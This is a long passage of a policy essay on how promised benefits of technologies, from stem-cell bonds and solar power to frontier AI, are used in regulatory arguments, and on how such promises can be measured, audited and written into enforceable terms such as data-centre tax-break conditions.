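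Taxpayers cover the shortfall, because the state must repay the bonds whatever the research earns. The full cost is now about $12 billion, because voters narrowly approved another $5.5 billion in 2020. At the time, CIRM had no approved therapy and had collected little more than half a million dollars in royalties.

Nobody broke the law by missing the forecast. The measure's text, published by the California State Controller's Office, offered only an "opportunity" to benefit from royalties, although it stated flatly that the research would significantly reduce health costs. *Stem cell's shell game?*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, pointed out a year after the vote that the text never included the royalty figures. CIRM later told the California Stem Cell Report that it had never expected revenue sharing to repay the $3 billion, since terms harsh enough to do so would have driven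 companies away. That is a reasonable defence of the formula, and it is consistent with the forecast, in which royalties covered at most a fifth of the cost. The claim that the programme would pay for itself depended mainly on health savings, and no one had agreed to make up any shortfall in those savings.

### Solar panels

In April 1954, five months before Strauss's speech, Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell, and newspapers wrote of almost limitless energy from the sun. For a long time solar power fell further short of its promise than nuclear power did. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter set a goal of meeting 20 per cent of America's energy needs from solar and other renewable sources by 2000. The share that year was about 6 per cent, mostly from dams and burning wood.

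Solar panel prices then collapsed, and by 2019 a panel cost less than half of one per cent of its 1976 price per watt, after inflation. Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford compared 2,905 published projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 per cent a year and none reached 6 per cent, while the actual fall was 15 per cent a year. In 2011 the US Department of Energy set a target that looked ambitious, to cut the cost of power from large solar plants to about six cents per kilowatt-hour by 2020. In 2017 it announced that the industry had already met it.

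Solar power fared differently from nuclear power in large part because of the technology itself. Factories make solar panels in enormous numbers, and the price has fallen by about a fifth each time total production has doubled. A manufacturer can try an improvement on next month's panels. A reactor takes years to build, often to a design adapted for its site, so engineers have far fewer chances to learn, and each mistake costs more.

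The form of public support mattered too. From 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for twenty years, but only for electricity they delivered, so owners of panels that didn't work earned nothing. The guarantee also created a large market, which helped manufacturers cut costs. German households paid for it through a surcharge on their bills, but much of the benefit went to people elsewhere who bought cheap panels later.

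Solar power became cheap, but many of the factory jobs promised with it did not last. Solyndra, an American solar manufacturer, went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a $535 million federal loan guarantee. Much of the solar industry that German officials had hoped to build at home moved to China.

### What past technologies can show about AI

The examples of Strauss and Proposition 71 do not establish that AI's promises will fail as well. People remember Strauss's phrase "too cheap to meter" because it was wrong. They rarely quote his other forecasts from the same speech, which included longer lives, faster and safer travel, and an end to great regional famines. The Atlantic Council judges that much of this had come true by 2018, although one of the worst famines in history began in China within five years of the speech. But these forecasts should not count as successes for atomic energy,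 which had little to do with most of them.

Four well-known cases can't show how often such promises come true. To estimate that, a researcher would need to list the promises made in a given year before knowing the results, and follow all of them. The estimate would also depend on when the results were checked. A historian writing in 2000 would have counted solar power as a failure. *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021) compares large technological changes to the building of cathedrals, because both can take decades. One of its French examples is hybrid maize. A national plan aimed to raise yields from 15 to 20 quintals (1.5 to 2 tonnes) per hectare between 1948 and 1952. Farmers began with imported American seed, and French breeders produced high-yielding varieties suited to local conditions only in the late 1950s, after the plan's target date.

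AI has already beaten some forecasts by years. In August 2021, forecasters hired by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best system to score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and about 50 per cent by 2025. A Google model reached 50 per cent in June 2022. Slow progress in earlier technologies is therefore a poor reason to expect slow progress in AI. But a test score is not yet a benefit to the public. The price of sequencing a genome also fell very quickly, and patients still had to wait for treatments.

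The cases are more useful as evidence about how to write a promise down. The American solar target had a unit, a number and a date, and electricity buyers could compare it with the price they were paying. Clinton's statement about disease had none of these, so researchers had to choose their own measure, and anyone who disliked the result could dispute that choice. Proposition 71 came with both kinds of promise. An accountant can check the royalties exactly, but a 1 per cent saving on stroke treatment would be hard to detect even if it existed. AI developers' promises to cure diseases are closer to the forecast of health savings, which was also what made the bonds look affordable.

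Someone also has to keep the record. CIRM has royalty figures because award recipients owe royalties, but Lewis's slide on returned funds first appeared in June 2026, 21 years after the agency began, because a board member had kept asking. The slide doesn't list savings in health care. CIRM's board is not well placed to press for a fuller record, because five institutions represented on it have received $1.8 billion in awards. Harold Shapiro, who led an outside review of the agency, said of the directors, "They make proposals to themselves, essentially."

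The terms that decided who paid were set before anyone knew the outcome. American utility regulation let companies pass on the cost of reactors, so customers were exposed to unforeseen overruns. Germany had agreed to pay only for power it received. California had agreed to a small share of licence fees and no equity, and it was too late to ask for more when Forty Seven sold for $4.7 billion.

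## How promised benefits are used in arguments over AI regulation

Lawmakers who drop or weaken a safety rule give up some protection, and promoters of AI often offer future benefits as the reason to do so. Their central argument is about the cost of delay:

1. AI will bring large benefits.
2. A proposed rule would delay or reduce them.
3. The loss would exceed the harm that the rule prevents.
4. Lawmakers should therefore drop or weaken the rule.

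Large benefits from AI are plausible, but they count against a rule only if they depend on the activity it restricts. Under a rule about training next year's models, researchers could keep using this year's models in the laboratory. If three companies could each produce the same advance, delaying one of them may not harm patients. Some versions of the argument name no specific benefit. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, urges Congress to address core concerns "without sacrificing AI innovation", which could include better-targeted advertising as well as cures.

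How long a rule delays a model's release depends on what the rule requires. Publishing a safety plan takes staff time but need not delay a release, whereas a compulsory test can delay one for as long as the tester takes. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law includes a compulsory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a deadline would let the developer release the model if the evaluation was unfinished. The deadline would therefore limit how long the evaluation could make patients wait.

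Some rules may even help the benefits of AI arrive sooner. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues for deregulation, yet it identifies the bottleneck as slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, rather than a shortage of models. It attributes slow adoption in fields such as health care partly to complex regulation, but also to distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. A hospital might start using a tool sooner if an independent body had tested it.

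### When delay costs lives

The argument against slowing AI down is strongest when the benefit is a cure that works. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that if people slow AI down, the deaths it could have prevented are a form of murder. The language is extreme, but the point is sound. When American regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, the disease was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day, so time spent on review meant more deaths. Regulators also have a reason to neglect such deaths, because the public blames them for approving a dangerous drug but seldom for the people who die waiting for a good one.

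The cost of delay is simple to state:

lives lost to delay = deaths the treatment would prevent each year × years by which the rule delays it for patients

Suppose a treatment would prevent 100,000 deaths a year and a rule delays it by three months, which leads to 25,000 deaths. Suppose the rule also lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points, which prevents 10,000 deaths on average. On these invented numbers, the rule does more harm than good. But if the rule delays patients' access to the treatment by only a fifth of that time, the delay leads to 5,000 deaths, and the rule prevents more deaths than it causes.

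The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a delay in AI development would delay treatments for patients, and how much danger the rule removes. Neither is well known. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation. A model that arrives three months late could still make a drug three months late, if every later step has to wait for it. But Amodei also expects AI to produce so many candidates that they will overload the approval system. Drugs would then be waiting for trials anyway, so a short delay in finding more of them might make little difference to patients.

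Amodei proposes regulating AI models more strictly and the drugs they help discover more flexibly, for example by accepting computer predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests. This applies the argument that delay does harm to drug regulation, where the delay is longest. It also makes drug safety depend on a prediction about AI, so regulators would need evidence that the new methods work before dropping the old ones.

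The risks of AI are as hard to estimate as its promised benefits. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause severe harm, and some of the disasters they fear have no precedent from which to calculate a rate. Because both the promised cures and the feared disasters are uncertain, neither automatically outweighs the other.

Even where the harm from delay is larger, lawmakers do not have to drop the rule. They could speed up the review, exempt medical research, or grant relief that ends if the benefit does not arrive. Such relief would need a measure of the benefit, a deadline and somebody responsible for it.

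### Benefit claims in four policy documents

Four documents from 2025 and 2026 show how rarely promises about AI come with those details. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out principles for regulation at the request of the state's governor, Gavin Newsom. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan a month later. In December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). OpenAI published its policy agenda in June 2026.

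| Document | Promised or claimed benefit | Measure | Deadline | Who must deliver it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, June 2025 | "Transformative benefits" in fields from agriculture to medicine | None | None | Nobody |
| White House plan, July 2025 | A "golden age of human flourishing" and a higher standard of living for all Americans | No target, though agencies are to study jobs and productivity | None | Nobody |
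| Order in the Federal Register, December 2025 | "Tremendous benefits" already delivered | None, apart from "trillions of dollars" of investment | None | Nobody |
| OpenAI agenda, June 2026 | AGI that benefits everyone, and an excellent life for all | Comparisons of users by sex, age and income | None | OpenAI, but only as its stated mission |

Trump's order set deadlines and conditions for public bodies but required nothing of the developers who stood to gain. The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary had 90 days to identify the most onerous ones. States with those laws were to lose access to some federal broadband money. Agencies also had to consider whether they could make other grants conditional on a state's agreement not to enforce its AI law.

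The order also told officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety, most rules on data-centre infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI. States would therefore keep some of their best opportunities to bargain for benefits, since they could still set terms for data centres and for companies selling them AI.

The Action Plan comes closest to measuring benefits. It proposes that federal agencies measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as health care, and study its effects on jobs and wages. Those studies could test the promise of higher living standards, but the plan does not make deregulation depend on their results.

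In California, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which outsiders would verify safety, including developers' claims about the risks of their models. Their report leaves out the environmental effects of data centres and AI's effects on work, so it does not cover promises about jobs, which are among the easier ones to check.

OpenAI's figures describe who has access to its product. For example, it reports that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it, which shows little about how much those users gain. In the agenda, OpenAI supports policies that "hold companies accountable for delivering on their commitments", but it does so in a passage about taxes and incentives for data centres and does not extend the idea to its promises about AGI.

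OpenAI has changed its position on regulation while continuing to promise shared prosperity. In January 2025, its *AI in America* called for alternatives to a "growing patchwork" of state and international rules that might make the United States less competitive. By June 2026, the company supported three state laws on frontier AI as steps towards a federal one.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

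Benefits can also be a reason to regulate. Bommasani and colleagues want AI to remain safe so that people can realise its benefits. Amodei (2026) opens *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by saying that he moved from biology into AI in the hope of finding better treatments for major diseases. He cites AI's benefits as one reason not to pause its development. He also argues that careful choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small, so society can be safe without giving up the benefits.

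Amodei proposes five principles for legislation, Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model, and the government could block its training or release. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. To set that limit, Amodei prefers capability thresholds, which a model could cross only with matching safeguards, to a cap on computing power, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0*.

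All five principles concern risk. They would not require Anthropic to produce the treatments the essay opens with, or to report on progress towards them.

The waiting period might last 60 to 90 days, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). It would limit how developers use a new model to improve later ones, so biologists could use the new model immediately. Later generations of models would be delayed, and the delays could accumulate. If four generations each waited 90 days and the developer could do no other useful work in the meantime, the last would arrive almost a year late. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period, which Amodei expects could lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

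David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council and signed the AI Action Plan, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", which means that an industry, or a company within it, turns regulation to its own advantage. Sacks argues that testing and audits impose fixed costs that a large developer with a single family of models can absorb but businesses that build many small, customised models cannot. He had already accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", as reported in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

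Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million audit would be trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but ruinous for a startup with $10 million. Whether the startup would need the audit depends on the law. Amodei's testing proposal in June covered only models above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt most small models. A legislature would still have to decide how to treat a small company that customises a very large model. VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, which a broad exemption could leave untested.

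In August, Amodei replied to similar criticism by saying that the effect of regulation "really depends" on what it consists of, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that put frontier companies at a disadvantage (Fortune, 2026). Parekh reports that Amodei's November plan would make federal law mainly a minimum that states could exceed, which supports his claim. A company that wanted to escape scrutiny would gain more from a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws.

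Anthropic does have a commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A leading company might welcome a rule that kept its rivals from catching up. Karpf's objection differs from Sacks's because Karpf supports regulation but does not trust the industry to police itself. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also has interests to consider, since venture capital firms invest in startups. A lawmaker can set these motives aside and ask which companies would bear the costs of a rule, and whether it would slow the company that proposed it.

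### Whether promises changed any decision

Claims about AI's benefits accompany many regulatory decisions, but there is little evidence that the claims caused the decisions. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared Andreessen's manifesto with one text from each of two other groups, one worried about human extinction and the other about AI's present harms. They concluded that such narratives could enter policymaking and narrow the options people consider, but they did not trace the influence of any of the three on a decision.

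In 2025 the Trump administration sought a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reports that advocates of states' rights and of children's safety online had argued that the moratorium would harm consumers. Five months later Trump pursued much the same aim by executive order. Promises about AI had changed little by then, but the decision had moved from the Senate to a president who already favoured the policy.

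In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and warned that it might hold back innovation that serves the public good. The warning is good evidence that he had the promised benefits in mind, but he objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest models without regard to how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law based on disclosure. Developers were promising at least as much by then, so the differences between the bills better explain why he signed it than any change in the promises.

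Promised benefits also failed to prevent one of the most severe restrictions so far. The Trump administration had promised a golden age through lighter rules, but it acted quickly when it became concerned that Fable 5, an Anthropic model, could carry out cyberattacks. In June 2026 it used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from the model. According to LawAI, this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public.

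Officials may also want deregulation for reasons that have little to do with cures. Fortune (2026) reported in January that advocates of deregulation tend to cite the need to keep pace with competitors. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, gave Stanton two explanations for why Republicans had not acted: the party was focused on AI's economic benefits, and Trump's support for the industry's leaders left party members no room to act. If the second explanation is right, Republicans may have cited the promised benefits mainly to defend a position they could not easily abandon.

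### What frontier AI laws require

Developers told the White House in 2023 that they would help address society's greatest challenges, but neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a developer to deliver a public benefit or to report whether one has arrived. Both laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The legislators who led these laws and a similar one in Illinois call them "frontier AI safety laws" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

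SB 53 comes closest to addressing promised benefits by requiring developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, listing the model's intended uses. A company could list drug discovery and never have to disclose whether any drug resulted. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not about benefits.

One part of SB 53 does aim at a public benefit. It creates a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and others access to the computing power AI requires. The duty falls on the state, and the cluster depends on funding from the legislature. SB 1047 also included CalCompute. Tech Policy Press points out that OpenAI opposed that bill but later proposed a "Right to AI" with a similar purpose. It acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to state regulation or to the details rather than to the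 goal.

Safety laws reasonably omit a duty to deliver cures, since no company can guarantee a discovery. A duty to report would be much easier to meet. If a developer cites future medicines when lobbying against a rule, a legislature could require the developer to publish each year which drug candidates its models had helped find and how far each had progressed in trials.

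## How to check whether a promised benefit has arrived

Even if a legislature required developers to report each year on the cures they had promised, someone would still have to decide whether the reports showed a benefit. That person, who might be an auditor, a regulator or a journalist, needs to answer five questions:

1. What should be counted? A benefit needs a unit, such as deaths, dollars or hours of warning.
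2. Compared with what? The baseline might be an earlier year, a rival product or a group of people who went without.
3. How much is additional? Additionality is the part of a benefit that would not have occurred without the permission or the promise.
4. Who received it? A large average gain may miss the people to whom the developer made the promise.
5. By what date? Without a deadline, a developer can always reply that the benefit is on its way.

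### AI and hurricane forecasts

Few of AI's benefits are as easy to measure as better hurricane forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and strength every six hours, and afterwards determines its actual path and strength. It publishes a database of its forecast errors going back to 1970 (National Hurricane Center, 2026). The center began using AI models in June 2025, and one of the best comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

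The two main errors forecasters measure are track error, the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions, and intensity error, the difference between its forecast and actual wind speeds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, a paper in *Nature*, tested DeepMind's model on storms from 2023 to 2025 and found that it gained a day or more of lead time over leading models on both measures. Its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as those models' two-day forecasts.

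A model can predict a storm's track well but its intensity badly. In 2025 an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple estimate based on past storms (Lowry 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). The centre's own researchers acknowledge that AI models persistently underestimate the strength of storms (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues 2026, *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*).

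Neither error measures how steady a forecast is, which matters to an official deciding whether to evacuate a town. Lowry explains that the Hurricane Center gives up some accuracy to avoid sudden changes in its forecasts. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had a much lower track error than the official forecast, but at first its predictions shifted far more from one to the next.

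The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. The 2025 figure in the first row below comes from *Google’s new hurricane model was breathtakingly good this season*, the 2026 figure from Lowry, and the comparison for Hurricane Melissa from slides by NOAA, the federal agency that includes the Hurricane Center.

| Baseline | Track error of DeepMind's model |
|---|---|
| The main US global model, five days ahead, 2025 | 165 nautical miles against 360, or 54 per cent lower |
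| The official forecast, five days ahead, 2026 to 6 September | Up to 30 per cent lower |
| The official forecast for Hurricane Melissa, October 2025 | About the same or slightly lower |

The first comparison exaggerates what the public gained, because the US model was the worst of those compared and forecasters would not have relied on it alone. The other two probably understate the gain, because the Hurricane Center's staff could see DeepMind's predictions when they wrote the official forecast, so that forecast already included some of the benefit of AI.

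To measure what the AI model adds, a researcher could combine forecasts from the models that forecasters normally use, with and without the AI model's forecasts, and compare the accuracy of the two combinations on the same storms. The *Nature* paper reports a test of this kind, in which adding DeepMind's predictions to a weighted average made it substantially more accurate.

The evidence from a single storm is weaker. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) credits the company's model with helping the Hurricane Center make a "historic forecast" that Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica. The official five-day track error for Melissa was about half the recent average, which is consistent with that claim, but nobody knows what the forecasters would have predicted without the model. Some of the credit also belongs to older, publicly funded work. Dan Brown, head of the centre's operations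 division, pointed out in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that physics-based models provided the baseline on which the AI models were trained.

Forecasts were also improving before AI. Google DeepMind equates its advance with roughly a decade of earlier progress, so part of the benefit may be that people received better forecasts ten years sooner. That is valuable, but less so than a benefit that would never have come without AI. Even if none of the benefit would have come without AI, little of it would depend on a tax break for a data centre, because the model can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips.

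The official forecasts are free and Google has released the model for anyone to use, but a family without a car may receive an extra day's warning and still be unable to leave. Evacuation figures by district or income would show more about who benefited than the number of model downloads.

The date of the check also matters. The Hurricane Center reviews each season the following spring. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 2025 season. Lowry's figures for 2026 stop in early September, before the year's first Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, formed in October.

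### From a better forecast to lives saved

Google DeepMind notes that tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people and caused $1.4 trillion in losses over the past 50 years. It does not estimate how many lives or dollars its model has saved. The totals show how serious the problem is, but a forecast can prevent only some of the harm. People who are warned can leave the coast, but their houses remain exposed to the storm.

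A more accurate forecast saves a life only if it leads officials to issue a better warning, and that warning leads someone who would have stayed in danger to leave or take shelter. Comparing deaths before and after forecasters began using the model would not isolate that effect, because one storm may hit a city and the next an empty coast.

*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted that the storm Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle. Researchers could use local records to find out whether Florida officials ordered evacuations earlier because of the AI forecast, and whether Louisiana avoided unnecessary ones. They would need to do this for many storms, including those that the model got wrong.

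The economists Renato Molina and Ivan Rudik estimated in 2024 that improvements in forecasts since 2007 had cut the total cost of a major US hurricane by 19 per cent, or about $5 billion on average. Their estimate covers forecasting as a whole, so it shows that the last step can be measured but not how much AI has contributed.

### An audit of the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Most of the commitments concerned safety, security and public trust. The eighth, to help address society's greatest challenges, was closer to a benefit promise.

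Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, partly with an AI search tool. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76 per cent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

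The companies met 53 per cent of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average on the eighth commitment was 35 per cent.

| Indicator for the eighth commitment | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Support research on AI for challenges such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats | 9 |
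| Support education and training so that students and workers benefit from AI | 8 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

No company met all three. Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce met two each. Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI met none, although Anthropic scored 80 per cent overall.

These scores measure whether a company supported an activity, so they are weak evidence of what the activity achieved. Google met the research indicator because it had worked on projects to support researchers in health care and energy. Amazon did not, because Wang and colleagues considered its services for drug developers ordinary business. That is a sensible way to separate a public commitment from a sale, but a commercial service might help more patients than a donated one. Adobe met the education indicator by launching a programme to reach 30 million learners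 by 2030, and its score did not depend on how many of them finished a course.

The audit also cannot show what the commitments changed, since a company could receive credit for work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done to meet a commitment, perhaps six months after making it, and suggest that these reports could clarify whether companies had changed their behaviour.

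The results are almost two years old. A new audit might credit Anthropic for its 2026 work on protein design, for example, although the rule that excluded Amazon's commercial services could also exclude some of that work.

### An audit of claims about the climate

AI companies often argue that their technology will help cut greenhouse gas emissions, even as their data centres use more electricity. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) examined the evidence offered for 154 such claims. The claims came from eight sources: two chapters of a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an academic article, four publications from Microsoft or its staff, and Google's 2025 environmental report.

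Only 26 per cent of the claims cited published academic research, while 36 per cent cited no evidence. Another 29 per cent relied on corporate publications, and the remaining 8 per cent on sources such as news reports, campaign groups and unpublished papers.

Joshi also sorted the claims by kind of AI. All but four concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as software that predicts wind speeds or identifies plants in satellite images. The other four concerned consumer generative AI, meaning general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. One of these was the claim that an AI assistant helps programmers write code up to 55 per cent faster, which is not a cut in emissions.

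The distinction matters because generative AI is expected to use far more electricity than traditional AI, six to fourteen times as much in 2030 in scenarios Joshi cites. A small forecasting program that makes a wind farm more efficient is no reason to approve a power station for a chatbot. However, Joshi's categories overstate the contrast, because the traditional group includes generative systems built for narrow tasks and 17 claims in which the type of AI was unclear. The line is also harder to draw in drug research, where Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models have run specialist design programs.

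Environmental campaign groups, including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth US, commissioned and published Joshi's study. Their press release, Climate Action Against Disinformation's *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax*, described 74 per cent of the claims as "unproven", which goes further than the data. Joshi recorded what kind of source each claim cited but did not test whether the claim was true. The kind of source doesn't show whether a claim is true, because a company's web page may contain sound measurements and a published paper may be wrong. Joshi accepts that some of the examples involve measured reductions, and has published the data so that others can check the coding.

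Google defended its estimates, saying they came from "a robust substantiation process grounded in the best available science", according to e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*. Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond.

Some of Joshi's strongest evidence comes from following individual claims to their source. Google had repeatedly said that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030. Joshi traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which based it on experience with clients.

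Another claim concerned Solar API, a Google service that uses aerial images to assess roofs for solar panels. Google reported that the service would help partners cut emissions by 6 million tonnes, about 6,000 times what running it emitted in 2024. But that figure covered all the savings from solar installations that the service had assisted, including installations that people would have built without it. If only one in twenty would not have been built without the service, the additional saving would have been about 300,000 tonnes, which is 5 per cent of the published figure but still far more than the emissions from running the service.

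Google more recently estimated that nine of its products helped people and organisations cut emissions by 41 million tonnes in 2025. To judge how much of that reduction is additional, a reader would again need to know what each product's users would have done without it.

### Missing evidence and misleading targets

A claim without published evidence may still be true. A hospital, for example, may have recorded better results with an AI system and never published them. Companies may also keep information private for commercial or security reasons, and only one of the eight White House commitments required them to report publicly. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found little or no evidence, so a zero means that the company had not publicly shown that it met the indicator, not that it had broken its commitment.

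How an official should handle missing evidence depends on the decision. A council voting on a tax break can't record a claim as unknown and wait indefinitely, as a historian of AI's benefits could, and the developer usually holds the records. If the developer cites a benefit as a reason for the tax break but won't share the evidence, the council should give that benefit no weight.

Evidence that a company has met a target can also mislead if the target is only loosely connected to its purpose. One White House commitment was to label AI-generated sound and images so that people could recognise them. Wang and colleagues gave full marks to the eight companies whose main models produced neither, which helped make this the highest-scoring commitment. Without those automatic points, the average for the whole audit would fall from 53 to 50 per cent. The researchers also gave Meta credit for protecting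 children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A developer that promised only to reduce the average track error of hurricane forecasts could keep that promise by improving forecasts for storms far out at sea, while people on the coast saw little difference. A better target would give separate figures for storms that threatened land.

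### From a discovery to public benefit

AI has produced impressive scientific results in 2026, and a checker should not dismiss them just because their benefits have yet to arrive. DeepMind's forecasts and the proteins that Claude designed both passed tests against the physical world, but they differ in how much work remains before the public benefits.

The Hurricane Center could use the AI model's predictions within months because it already had forecasters, a warning system and an audience. A newly designed protein has no comparable system in place to bring it to patients, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. Even a treatment that works may not reach patients, as happened when Orchard Therapeutics dropped the gene therapy for bubble baby disease.

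Evaluators can track this process before it ends. In the first few years, they might count the AI-designed drugs that have entered human trials. Later, they would count the drugs approved, then count the patients treated and measure how much longer they lived. The early figures are evidence of progress, but reporting them as cures would count benefits that may never come.

### Writing a promise that can be checked

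A checkable promise must at least answer the five questions before the public body grants the permission, and name someone other than the developer to collect the data and publish the result. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show the goal had been met. This would prevent many later arguments.

The eighth White House commitment gave early cancer detection as an example of a challenge that companies would support research to address. A state that wanted to turn this into a testable promise could write:

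> In January 2028 the developer will give free software for reading lung scans to 20 of the state's 40 public hospitals, chosen by lottery. The other 20 will receive it in January 2031. During 2029 and 2030, doctors will diagnose at least 10 per cent fewer advanced lung cancers per 100,000 residents in the areas served by the first 20 hospitals than in those served by the other 20. The state cancer registry will count the cases, give separate figures for low-income districts and publish the results by 31 December 2031.

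The numbers are invented, and a real agreement would need figures based on a pilot study. The hospitals that wait provide the baseline. Because a lottery decides which hospitals get the software first, the two groups should be similar in other ways, and a large difference between them would probably be due to the software. The state would also have to ask whether the developer was already planning to give the software away, in which case the permission would have produced no additional benefit.

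The promise is defined by the number of advanced cancers because the number of early ones would be easy to inflate. Software that flagged many harmless growths would increase early diagnoses without helping anyone, and some patients would have unnecessary surgery. A fall in advanced cases is a better sign that patients are benefiting, though the registry would have to follow them for longer to find out whether fewer died.

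The test would make patients at half the hospitals wait three years for software that might help them. A developer could also reasonably object that it does not control whether doctors use the software or patients come for scans. The state could then hold the developer to supplying the software on time and paying for the trial, which it does control. The 10 per cent reduction would remain a prediction, so the state should not grant a larger permission because of it.

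## Tax breaks for data centres and the clawbacks attached to them

Cities and states that give data centres tax relief often ask for a set number of jobs or dollars in return, so these deals show how well benefit conditions work in practice. At least 38 American states offer tax incentives for data centres, according to the *2026 tax preference review* (2026), an audit by Washington State's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Committee (JLARC). Many of the recipients are landlords or cloud companies rather than frontier AI developers, but developers such as Meta and Google use the same programmes. Companies usually start saving tax with their first purchases, but they may not have to create the required jobs for five or six years.

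### How the relief works

Texas exempts qualifying data centres from its 6.25 per cent state sales tax. The Texas Tribune lists servers, software, cooling systems, generators and electricity among the exempt purchases. The state comptroller certifies each applicant. The owner of a building larger than 100,000 square feet must agree to invest $200 million over five years and create 20 jobs that pay at least 120 per cent of the area's median salary. For buildings larger than 250,000 square feet, a longer exemption requires $500 million, 40 jobs and a payment to reserve capacity on the grid. A company can meet all these criteria even if it would have built in Texas without the exemption.

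A property-tax abatement reduces the yearly bill on land, buildings or equipment, as in El Paso. Local bodies grant these, usually after negotiating with the company. Public Citizen's *Texas Data Center Policy Guide* tells residents who want to stop one to watch their city and county agendas, and to ask the school board about a separate break that school districts can offer. In Ohio, a state board called the Ohio Tax Credit Authority votes on each sales-tax exemption, which gives officials a chance to refuse one.

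The sales-tax exemption is the harder of the two to budget for, because it applies again whenever the owner replaces equipment, and servers that run AI may last only three years. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) cites an estimate by the Tax Foundation, a research group, that a $5 billion data centre could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on machinery and equipment. Texas would forgo $62.5 million a year in sales tax on $1 billion of annual purchases, for up to 20 years, and the company would still have to provide only 40 jobs.

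### Why the cost outruns the forecast

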